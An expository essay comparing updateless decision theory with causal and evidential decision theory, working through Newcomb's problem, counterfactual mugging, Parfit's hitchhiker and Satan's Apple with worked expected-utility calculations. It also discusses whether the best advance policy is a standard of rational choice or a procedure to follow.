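# Updateless decision theory as a standard of rational choice and as a procedure to follow

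## What a decision theory judges: acts, policies and procedures

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice. An agent who follows it asks which plan for responding to every possible observation looked best before she made any of those observations, and then does what that plan prescribes for the observation she has made. She keeps to the plan even when she has learned that following it now will do her more harm than good. The computer engineer Wei Dai set out the theory in 2009. Its main rivals are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), which philosophers have debated since the 1970s.

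All three answer the question of what an agent should do, given what she believes and wants. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, in most examples a person. Decision theorists largely leave aside whether her beliefs are reasonable and her wants worth having, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality.

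### Expected utility

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. One way to find these numbers is to offer her gambles. Suppose she likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery ticket with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. The end points could be any two numbers, as long as Cardiff's is higher, but Bangkok would still lie three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. In the puzzles that follow, utility increases linearly with money.

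Agents rarely know which outcome an act will have. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the orthodox rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 5 to her if she has not studied and only 1 if she has, because she dislikes studying. Failing is worth −2 if she has not studied and −8 if she has. She gives herself a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so by this rule she should study.

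Studying changes her chance of passing, so the average for studying should use the probability that she passes *if she studies*. If she ignored this, she could argue from dominance against studying. One act dominates another if it has the better outcome in every state of the world, and whether she passes or fails, she is better off not having studied. EDT and CDT differ over what "if she studies" means.

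In EDT it means ordinary conditional probability. Writing P for probability, U for utility, A for an act and S for a state, and summing over the states:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

P(S | A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A, so the formula measures how good it would be to learn that she had done A. CDT has several formulations that agree in normal cases. One of them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts, goes back to a letter that Robert Stalnaker sent to David Lewis in 1972:

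EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A & S)

Here A > S is the conditional "if I did A, S would come about". The student gets the same advice from both formulas because studying helps her pass. The formulas give different results when an act is evidence of something it does not help bring about. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but the first toss does not influence the second.

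### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case of this kind, and Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, often called Omega, has already forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to one-box, and left it empty if he expected her to two-box. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time. The agent knows all of this, and nothing she does now can change what is in the boxes.

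| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For EDT the probabilities depend on the choice, because the choice is excellent evidence about the forecast:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box. They would do so even if the predictor were much less accurate, because with these sums of money, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff by EDT's calculation at any accuracy above 50.05%.

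Under CDT, the choice makes no difference to the agent's probability p that the million is there, because it cannot cause a past forecast. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever p is. On this view, the dominance argument that misled the student is good reasoning here.

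One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the winners were lucky in what the predictor put in front of them. Schwarz notes that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but flying business class did not make them rich. He also gives an argument for two-boxing that I find hard to answer except with a flat denial.

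A friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise her to take both boxes, whether the opaque box was full or empty. The agent therefore knows what the friend would say without having to ask.

EDT also has an awkward case. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A follower of EDT who enjoys smoking gives it up, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A follower of CDT smokes, because abstaining would not remove the lesion.

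Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus because the problem lacks concrete detail. If the predictor relies on statistical patterns that a real experimenter could exploit, he thinks one should clearly take both boxes. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts. The chooser could not then tell whether she was the person or the simulation, and even CDT would favour taking one box.

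### Plans, policies and learning

Someone who goes to bed planning to run at six may prefer to stay in bed when six comes. She still wants to be fit, but warmth and sleep matter more to her than they did the night before. This is an example of dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent prefers a choice in advance but rejects it when the time comes, though her basic aims have not changed.

A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best and assumes that she will carry it out. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and plans around it, perhaps by putting the alarm clock across the room. A resolute chooser who planned to get up at six does so because that was the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory favours sophistication, because choosing against one's present all-things-considered preferences seems to defy the notion of a preference. Anyone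 who defends UDT has to answer a similar objection.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of CDT who faces Newcomb's problem would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes his forecast, because doing so would cause him to expect one box. If nobody offers her the chance, she takes both boxes when the time comes. Unlike the early riser, whose tastes shift, she wants money just as much at both times, but by the time she chooses she can no longer influence the forecast.

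Learning alone can produce the same conflict. An agent starts with a prior, the probability distribution she uses to compare her options before she revises it in light of what she observes. The usual method of revision is conditionalisation, in which she discards the possibilities that the observation rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. For example, a fair die has a one-in-six chance of showing a six, but once she learns that it shows an even number, the chance is one in three.

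A policy is a function that assigns an action to every observation an agent might make. Evaluating a policy ex ante means calculating its expected utility under the prior, and the ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility. An updateless agent evaluates policies this way, while an updateful agent uses her updated beliefs to evaluate the acts now open to her.

An updateless agent can still act on what she learns. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, tastes both, and finds that she prefers hummus. Judged by the prior, he suggests, she ought to choose avocado, which is absurd. Abram Demski replies that the prior ranks policies, and that one of these is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to like. Suppose she thought it 70% likely that she would prefer avocado, and that the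 sandwich she prefers is worth 10 and the other 4. Always choosing avocado then has an expected value of 8.2 and always choosing hummus 5.8. Choosing the one she likes is worth 10, so the best policy has her eat the hummus.

In ordinary problems the two kinds of agent always agree in this way. The expected utility of a policy is a sum with one term for each possible observation. If each term depends only on what the policy prescribes for that observation, the agent can find the best policy by making the best choice after each observation separately, as an updateful agent does. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) makes the corresponding point about statistics: a Bayesian, who starts from a fixed prior and conditionalises, is dynamically consistent in any decision problem. Minimax rules, which guard against the worst case, don't guarantee dynamic consistency, because the prior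 that would justify such a rule varies with the problem.

This agreement can fail when a predictor is involved. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1 million in one box only if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the other when she sees the million. If the predictor is 99% accurate, a policy of leaving the $1,000 is worth about $990,000 in advance, and a policy of taking both boxes is worth about $11,000. Once the agent sees the million, she can have either $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and followers of both CDT and EDT take the larger sum. Her preferences have not changed; she has only learned what is in the box. But what she would do on seeing the million affects how likely she was to see it, so she cannot find the best policy by treating each observation separately. An updateless agent leaves the $1,000 because that policy was worth more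 in advance.

### Standards and procedures

Whether she is right to do so depends partly on what one wants from a decision theory. MacAskill criticizes functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's close relative of UDT, in which an agent chooses the best output for the decision function that she and any accurate model of her both compute. One of his complaints is that FDT's defenders conflate a standard of rational choice with a procedure to follow, and he illustrates the difference with chess. A player wins by checkmating the opposing king first, but one who thought only about checkmate would lose many games. Good players follow other rules that aren't part of the definition of winning, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

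In decision theory, a standard, or criterion of rightness, is what makes a decision correct, whether or not anyone reasons with it. A decision procedure is the method an agent actually uses to reach her decisions. Someone could act rightly by the utilitarian standard all her life without having heard of utilitarianism, and someone else could act worse by that standard because she tried to apply it. MacAskill takes CDT and EDT to be standards for acts. The claim that followers of FDT end up with more utility seems to him to be mostly about procedures. He would not want to use any of the three theories as a procedure himself, since the calculations are far beyond a human brain.

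A procedure can be rational to adopt by a given standard even though it leads to acts that are irrational by the same standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on CDT, a causal decision theorist can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the predictor, and still hold that one-boxing itself is irrational.

The same distinction applies to UDT. Someone might accept it as the standard of a good decision but decide by rules of thumb, because nobody can survey every policy. Someone else might think that taking both boxes is correct when the million is visible, yet have good reason to become an agent who leaves the $1,000 behind. We can therefore ask whether the ex ante optimal policy is the standard of a good decision, and whether it is still worth following for someone who denies or doubts that it is.

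## How updateless decision theory chooses

The usual example of updateless choice is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the online forum LessWrong.

Omega, who never lies and can predict what people would do, tells an agent that he has just tossed a fair coin. It landed tails, so he is asking her for $100. Had it landed heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he predicted that she would hand over the $100 on tails. The agent had not heard of this arrangement before the toss, so she had no chance to commit to paying. She will never meet Omega again, and her paying will do no good.

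### The calculation, step by step

She starts by listing the ways the world might have turned out, heads and tails, and gives each its prior probability of ½. She knows that the coin landed tails, but she keeps heads on the list at its original weight.

She then lists her policies, which differ only in whether she pays when Omega asks. If the coin lands heads, she has nothing to decide, because Omega either gives her the money or doesn't. For each policy, she works out what she would receive in each world and averages the results.

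| Policy | Heads (½) | Tails (½) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying is the better policy because its expected value is ½ × $10,000 + ½ × (−$100) = $4,950. Finally, she applies this policy to her actual observation, that the coin landed tails and Omega wants $100, and pays.

An updateful agent conditionalises before she compares her options. Heads now has probability 0 and tails probability 1, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing $0. She keeps her money, whether she follows CDT or EDT. The updateful and updateless agents are both certain that the coin landed tails and that the $10,000 is out of reach, and critics of UDT see the updateless agent as simply choosing a known loss.

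The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. If he is right with probability p whichever policy she has, paying is worth ½ × p × $10,000 − $50 in advance, and refusing is worth ½ × (1 − p) × $10,000. Paying is better if p is greater than 0.505, so she has no reason to pay if he guesses at random.

### Choosing an output and choosing a policy

Dai set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), five months after Nesov's post. He was thinking about how to design an artificial agent, so he described the agent as a program, S. S takes an input, which encodes all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs S in one or more places.

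If S returns "pay" on a certain input, every part of the world that runs S on that input receives "pay". The choice also has consequences wherever the world contains a different program that always gives the same outputs as S, such as a predictor's accurate model of the agent. The agent looks for all these places and picks the output that leads to the best history of the whole world, without needing to work out first which one it occupies.

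Usually an agent cannot deduce everything that would follow from an output. Dai therefore supposes that it has a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how probable each history is for each output the agent might return. He doesn't explain how such a subroutine would work. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) gives a compact formal version in which the mathematical intuition is just a function that returns probabilities.

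The different ways of choosing are easiest to compare as formulas. Let w be a complete history of the world, o an observation, a an action and π a policy. The sums run over all histories. An updateful follower of EDT who has observed o chooses the action with the highest value of:

EU(a) = Σ P(w | o & a) × U(w)

This is EDT's formula from before, with the observation added to the evidence. Dai's original theory, now known as UDT 1.0, replaces it with:

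EU(a) = Σ P(w | o → a) × U(w)

Here "o → a" means that the agent's response to o is a. The o only identifies which response is being evaluated. The sum isn't conditional on o, so it also includes histories in which she observes something else. In counterfactual mugging, "tails → pay" raises the probability that Omega hands over $10,000 in the histories where the coin lands heads.

The later version, UDT 1.1, evaluates whole policies:

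EU(π) = Σ P(w | π) × U(w)

The agent finds the policy with the highest value and does what it prescribes for o. As McAllister points out, this calculation is the same whatever she observes. Once she has found the best policy, she only has to remember it.

The two versions agree in counterfactual mugging because the policy has only one response to specify. Dai realised in 2010 that they can disagree when the policy has to specify more than one. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the fault with a coin problem. An experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers her a choice between $10 and $20. He also simulates what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way. If the two choices differ, she gets nothing.

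| Choice on heads | Choice on tails | What she receives |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |

A follower of UDT 1.1 compares the four rows and chooses $20 whichever way the coin lands. A follower of UDT 1.0 who sees heads compares only her possible responses to heads, so she needs an estimate of what she would have done on tails. Suppose she thinks she would have chosen $10 on tails with probability q, and that this doesn't depend on what she chooses on heads. Choosing $10 is then worth 10q, and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − q). If q is 0.9, the values are $9 and $2, so she chooses $10.

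She would reason the same way on tails. She therefore chooses $10 in both cases, as she expected, and ends up with half what she could have had. Changing either response on its own would leave her with nothing. To do better, she would have to change both together, but UDT 1.0 evaluates them one at a time.

She could avoid the trouble here by assuming that her two responses always match, but that wouldn't work if the experimenter changed the rules. Suppose he asks her to say "left" or "right" and pays her only if her answers on heads and tails differ. If she assumes that they match, she expects to get nothing whatever she says. If she instead assumes that they differ, both answers look equally good. If she then breaks the tie by saying "left", she will do so on both heads and tails, and again get nothing. A follower of UDT 1.1 can pick the policy "left on heads, right on tails" and get paid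 every time.

The drawback of UDT 1.1 is that an agent must compare a great many policies. With two possible actions and 20 possible observations, an agent using UDT 1.0 compares two outputs, while one using UDT 1.1 compares 2²⁰ policies, more than a million. Dai's original post describes even the simpler theory as a brute-force search only for ease of explanation, and he expected a real agent to use a cleverer method. From here on, "UDT" means UDT 1.1.

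### When updating makes no difference

We can now prove that updateless and updateful agents agree in ordinary problems. Suppose that an agent makes one observation and then acts once. The expected utility of a policy is the average of what she can expect after each observation, weighted by how likely that observation is:

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × V(o, π)

This sum runs over the possible observations, and V(o, π) is her expected utility if she has policy π and observes o. Now make two assumptions:

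- Her policy has no effect on how likely she is to make each observation, so P(o | π) is just P(o).
- Once she has observed o, her expected payoff depends only on the action she takes there, and not on what her policy prescribes for other observations. V(o, π) can then be written as v(o, π(o)), where π(o) is the action that the policy prescribes for o.

Substituting these gives:

EU(π) = Σ P(o) × v(o, π(o))

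Each term now contains only one of the policy's prescriptions. The agent can set the prescriptions independently, so she maximizes the sum by maximizing each term. She can't control P(o), so if it is above zero, the term for o is largest when she picks the action with the highest v(o, a). v(o, a) is the expected utility that an updateful follower of EDT would assign to a after observing o. The best policy therefore has her do, after each observation that might occur, what an updateful agent would do (or something equally good, if there are ties).

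Conditionalisation divides the probabilities of the possibilities consistent with o by P(o). This scales the expected utilities of all the actions available after o by the same factor, so it doesn't affect which is best. An updateless agent can therefore skip conditionalisation in these cases without loss.

A follower of CDT will also agree, as long as her action is not evidence of anything that it doesn't cause. In the original Newcomb's problem, her action is evidence of what the predictor has done, which it doesn't cause. The agent sees the same thing whatever the predictor has done, and both assumptions hold trivially when there is only one possible observation. UDT therefore agrees with EDT that she should take one box, while CDT has her take both. Because UDT and EDT agree here, the original problem doesn't help us decide whether to be updateless.

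The argument also covers longer problems if the agent's total payoff is the sum of what she earns at each step. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, a program states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The policy with the best average score is to state the proportion of red balls among those left, which is ½ at the start and 4/9 if the first ball was red.

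A Bayesian would give the same answers by updating on each draw. Dai's program could find them without updating, for example by generating random functions that map sequences of draws to predictions and keeping the one with the best average score.

In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), the LessWrong contributor AlephNeil extends the point to problems where earlier actions affect what later ones are worth. An agent can still solve these by ordinary updating, starting from the last decision and working backwards. This works if the problem is finite, she forgets nothing, and nobody in it responds to her policy itself.

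### Where the puzzles differ

In some standard puzzles, such as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent's policy affects what she is likely to observe.

Parfit's hitchhiker is similar. A man is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is good at predicting people will take him to town only if he would pay her once they arrived. AlephNeil puts the utility of being left in the desert at 0, of reaching town at 10, and of paying at −1. If the driver predicts correctly, a policy of paying is worth 9 and a policy of refusing is worth 0. Once the man is in town, however, refusing would leave him with 10 and paying with 9. An updateful agent would refuse at that point, and because the driver can foresee this, she leaves him in the desert.

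Such cases don't require a superhuman predictor. In an example from the LessWrong wiki's entry, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose she loses 10 from a theft and another 50 if she retaliates. Suppose Bob steals with probability 0.9 from people who would let it go and 0.05 from people who would retaliate. A policy of letting it go has an expected value of 0.9 × (−10) = −9, while a policy of retaliating has an expected value of 0.05 × (−60) = −3.

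If Bob steals, Alice loses 50 by retaliating and gains nothing. Standard game theory therefore discounts her threat, because it requires a plan to be worth carrying out from every point the players might reach (subgame perfection). UDT drops this requirement, and with these figures, it recommends that Alice retaliate.

In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the chance of tails is ½ whatever the agent's policy is, but what she receives on heads depends on what her policy prescribes for tails. The coin problem with $10 and $20 is similar, since what she receives for her choice on heads depends on what she would choose on tails.

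The absent-minded driver makes trouble in another way. He has to take the second exit to get home, but the two exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Say that the first exit is worth 0 to him, the second 4, and missing both 1. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. Let him instead continue with probability c at each exit. His expected utility in advance is:

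4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²

The driver's expected payoff is highest when c, his probability of continuing, is ⅔, which gives him 4/3. The proof above assumes one observation and one action, but a driver who continues at the first exit makes the same observation again at the second. To update, he would need the probability that he is at the first exit, which depends on how likely he is to continue, and that is what he is trying to decide. An updateless driver chooses c from the start of the journey, so he doesn't need to know where he is.

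### Timeless and functional decision theory

Dai's post did not use the name "updateless decision theory", according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. He presented it as a synthesis of ideas from discussions on LessWrong and some of his own. Yudkowsky had been working on what he called timeless decision theory (TDT), but Dai wrote that there seemed little hope it would be published soon. Yudkowsky later named Dai and Nesov as co-inventors of the updateless approach in *Updateless decision theories* (2016).

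TDT and UDT were both responses to problems in which other people predict or copy an agent's reasoning. A follower of either theory takes into account that an accurate model of her will reach the same decision she does. But TDT in its original form is updateful, and it treats the consequences of a choice more as CDT does.

Yudkowsky distinguishes the two theories by the problems that fairly test them. A problem is a fair test of updateful TDT only if the agent's payoff depends solely on how she behaves given what she has actually observed. For UDT, the payoff may also depend on how she would behave given any other observation. Counterfactual mugging is therefore a fair test of UDT but not of TDT, because an agent who sees heads is paid according to what she would have done on tails.

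Functional decision theory (FDT) came later, and Yudkowsky and Soares list Dai's post among its forerunners. They compare an agent and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, an agent who considers taking both boxes should suppose that her decision function returns "both boxes" wherever someone computes it, including in the predictor's model of her.

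If the function in fact returns "one box", it could not have returned "both boxes", just as 6288 + 1048 could not have been 7337. To consider what would happen if it had, FDT needs logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. Yudkowsky and Soares handle these much as CDT handles acts. They imagine changing the function's output and whatever depends on it, while leaving everything else as it was.

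Dai doesn't mind if people call FDT a version of UDT, but he does not endorse it as the best candidate for a theory of rational choice, because he thinks such a theory may not need logical counterfactuals. An agent who is still deliberating doesn't know what her decision function will return, so she can give each possible output a probability and ask how good the world is likely to be *given* that output, as a follower of EDT does with acts. The wiki entry quotes Nate Soares, who describes Dai as holding out for an approach of this kind.

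The choice between these methods could matter in the smoking lesion problem. A follower of FDT smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on what her decision function returns. It is less clear what a follower of UDT should do if she relies on conditional probabilities. AlephNeil argues that she smokes too. In Dai's picture, the agent has full control over her own program, but a lesion that made people choose to smoke would already have determined part of that program. AlephNeil concludes that UDT discards the correlation between the lesion and the decision.

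One reader replied that this looked like cheating, and the complaint seems fair. If the agent's prior contains a correlation between the lesion and a policy of smoking, her conditional probabilities will reflect it, and she will abstain as a follower of EDT would. She needs some reason to think that the correlation disappears once she accounts for how she makes decisions.

Defenders of EDT have proposed such a reason, known as the tickle defence. Someone with the lesion can already feel the craving it causes, so she learns nothing more about whether she has it by deciding to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that this defence can produce a version of EDT whose followers smoke but also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Dai would need a version whose followers smoke but take only one box.

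He would also need an account of how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that an agent has not yet worked out, including the outputs of her own decision function. Dai called this an open problem in 2009, and the wiki entry, last edited in January 2025, still describes it as unsolved.

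## The case for the best advance policy as the standard of rational choice

People who take one box in Newcomb's problem like to ask those who take two: if you're so smart, why ain't you rich? Philosophers first used this "why ain'cha rich" argument to support EDT against CDT. Defenders of UDT can turn it against both:

1. When agents who differ only in their decision theory face the same problem, those who follow the ex ante optimal policy can expect to end up with the most utility.
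2. If the followers of one decision theory generally do better than the followers of another, that is a reason to prefer the first theory.
3. So there is a reason to accept the ex ante optimal policy as the standard of rational choice.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, accepts the second premise, but only as a prima facie reason, which other considerations could outweigh.

### Who ends up richer

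UDT and EDT agree in the original Newcomb's problem, but not when the boxes are transparent. That version comes in two forms, which call for different policies. In the form described earlier, the predictor goes by how the agent would respond to seeing the million. He might instead go by her response to an empty box, and put in the million if he expects her to leave the $1,000 when she sees that the large box is empty. The agent has four possible policies. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, their expected payoffs are:

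| If she sees the million | If the large box is empty | He goes by her response to the million | He goes by her response to the empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Take the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $10,010 | $990,990 |
| Take the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

In the second row, a predictor who goes by her response to the million fills the box with probability 0.99, so she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. A predictor who goes by her response to the empty box fills it with probability 0.01, so she can expect only 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990.

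An updateless agent therefore needs to know which predictor she is dealing with. If he predicts her response to seeing the million, she leaves the $1,000 when the million is there and takes it when the large box is empty. If he predicts her response to seeing the empty box, she takes the $1,000 when the million is there and leaves it when the large box is empty, so in the rare case that she finds it empty, she gets nothing. In both forms of the problem, followers of CDT and EDT take all the money they see, so they can expect $11,000.

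In the version that Allan Gibbard and William Harper first discussed, the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do. Some people aren't allowed to play because they would take both boxes if they saw the million and only the large box if it was empty, so he can't forecast their choice correctly. Others would make either forecast come true, and Meacham assumes that a stingy predictor leaves the box empty for them. Only someone who would leave the $1,000 whatever she saw can count on the million.

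EDT also does worse than CDT in some problems. In an example from Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. A follower of EDT bets on the Red Sox whatever she hears, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. Over the series, she can expect to lose $7.

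A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. An updateless agent does the same. The rules exclude anyone whose bets would make a true forecast impossible, so she can choose between only two policies: always backing the Yankees or always backing the Red Sox.

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper in defence of FDT, describes a homeowner who hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to ask her for $1,000. He explains that he sent the letter because either she has no termites and will pay him, or she has termites and will not pay.

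A follower of EDT pays because paying is excellent evidence that her house is sound, but paying doesn't affect whether it has termites. Suppose one house in ten has them. People who would refuse to pay lose $100,000 on average, all of it from termites. People who would pay have termites just as often and also lose $1,000 whenever they don't have them, so their average loss is $100,900. Followers of CDT and updateless agents both refuse.

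| Expected payoff | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Transparent boxes (he goes by her response to the million) | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Ten baseball bets | $7 | −$7 | $7 |
| Termite letter | −$100,000 | −$100,900 | −$100,000 |

### Rewards for irrationality

Gibbard and Harper defend CDT by replying that if a predictor richly rewards people he expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich. Such cases are easy to invent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could make them rich by rewarding them and punishing everyone else.

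They think Newcomb's problem is different. We already know that choosing alphabetically works badly almost everywhere else, whereas the rationality of taking one box is still in dispute. How an agent reaches her decision also makes no difference to the predictor, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Meacham adds that Gibbard and Harper's reply shows only that CDT is consistent. Followers of EDT will answer that an act that predictably brings a reward is the rational one.

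Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks causal decision theorists should drop the complaint about rewarding irrationality and accept that rational agents sometimes end up worse off. They can still say that one-boxers were merely luckier in what the predictor put in front of them. Among people who can see the million, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

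Counterfactual mugging makes this reply more pressing, because people who would pay Omega do better only if we count what they win on heads as well as what they lose on tails. The performance argument depends on comparing agents by the payoff they could expect before they observed anything.

### Success as the test of a theory

Greene tries to justify comparing agents in this way. He treats decision theory as an experimental science that uses thought experiments. In a drug trial, researchers vary the treatment, control for everything else and measure the effect on the disease. A decision theorist can similarly vary the act and hold fixed whatever the act doesn't cause. Taking both boxes then always yields $1,000 more than taking one, whether or not the boxes are transparent.

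She can instead vary the agents' decision theories, let the predictor make an accurate forecast for each kind of agent, and see how much money they leave with. One-boxers now end up with far more in both problems. So in Greene's view, someone can favour one-boxing and still care only about causes, as long as they ask about the effects of decision theories rather than of acts.

A decision problem usually describes what the agent believes, and she might be wrong about the predictor. Greene therefore works out the average payoffs in a situation where her probabilities match the objective chances. He also assumes that she can calculate without limit, and he rules out tests in which the payoffs depend on which theory she follows rather than on what she would do. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, that is no evidence against CDT, just as a drug trial is no evidence against the drug if someone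 poisons all the patients who take it.

The approach clearly implies that the agent in the smoking lesion problem should smoke. Her decision theory has no more effect on whether she has the lesion than her smoking does. If she followed a theory that required her to abstain, she would lose the pleasure of smoking and be no healthier.

Greene's main reason for varying theories rather than acts is that it would be odd if an agent's rationality could keep her from her goals, as weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can. This will appeal to people who already think that being rational should leave an agent better off. A causal decision theorist can answer that a rational agent chooses the best act open to her but isn't guaranteed good options. Greene allows that studying acts is better in some contexts.

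Someone could also accept Greene's test without accepting UDT. In its causal form, the experiment begins when the agent can first adopt a decision theory. If the predictor made his forecast before she was born, her theory can't have influenced it. Greene says that comparing the wealth of one-boxers and two-boxers would then test whatever produced the agents rather than their rationality. A follower of UDT still takes one box in this case, because having that policy makes it much more likely that the million is there. Greene also suspects that no decision theory does best in every fair test.

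### Satan's Apple and the power to bind oneself

An agent can do badly by following CDT or EDT even when nobody is predicting her. In a case that Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne presented in 2004, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, starting with a half, a quarter and an eighth. He offers Eve the first piece, then the second 30 seconds later, then the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered every piece within a minute. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, which is worth 10 to her.

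Eve is better off taking any given piece, whatever she does with the others. If she is going to accept infinitely many of them, declining this one won't save her, and if she is going to accept only finitely many, one more will do no harm. So if she follows CDT or EDT and regards her decisions as independent of each other, she accepts every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had declined them all, and about 0.999 if she had stopped after ten. She can foresee this, but she has no reason to decline any particular piece.

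Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve's trouble comes from being unable to bind herself, which isn't a failure of rationality. If she could irrevocably bind herself to take some finite number of pieces, both CDT and EDT would permit it, and she would stay in Eden. They therefore don't count her trouble against either theory. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory.

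He rejects this principle, and his reasons support the following argument:

1. If a decision theory leads an agent into a foreseeable disaster, and another theory would have saved her using only the acts she actually had, that counts against the first theory.
2. CDT and EDT lead Eve into such a disaster.
3. A theory on which she does what she would have bound herself to do can save her, using only the acts of accepting and declining.
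4. So Satan's Apple counts in favour of such a theory and against CDT and EDT.

Defenders of the Binding Principle reject the first premise. Meacham answers them by examining a similar excuse for CDT in Death in Damascus. In this case, a man must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has made a very reliable forecast of which city the man will choose and has written it in an appointment book. The man will die if he goes to that city. If he follows CDT, the surer he becomes that he will go to Aleppo, the better Damascus looks, and vice versa.

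The instability disappears if he can toss a coin that Death can't predict, which would also give him an even chance of surviving. But the coin makes it a different problem with a better option, so it doesn't show how well CDT handles the original. Similarly, Eve isn't helped by the fact that she would have been all right with options she lacks. Some decision theories could have saved her without binding. If none could have, we could hardly blame CDT and EDT for failing to.

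The Binding Principle also has the result, unwelcome to causal decision theorists, that the "why ain'cha rich" argument no longer works against EDT but can still work against CDT. A follower of EDT who could bind herself would commit to taking one box before she saw the transparent boxes, so by this principle her poverty in that problem doesn't count against EDT. The baseball bets don't count against it either, for the same reason. But if the predictor in Newcomb's problem made his forecast before the agent was born, a follower of CDT can't influence it by binding herself. She therefore takes both boxes even if she has the power to bind herself, and the argument still works against CDT.

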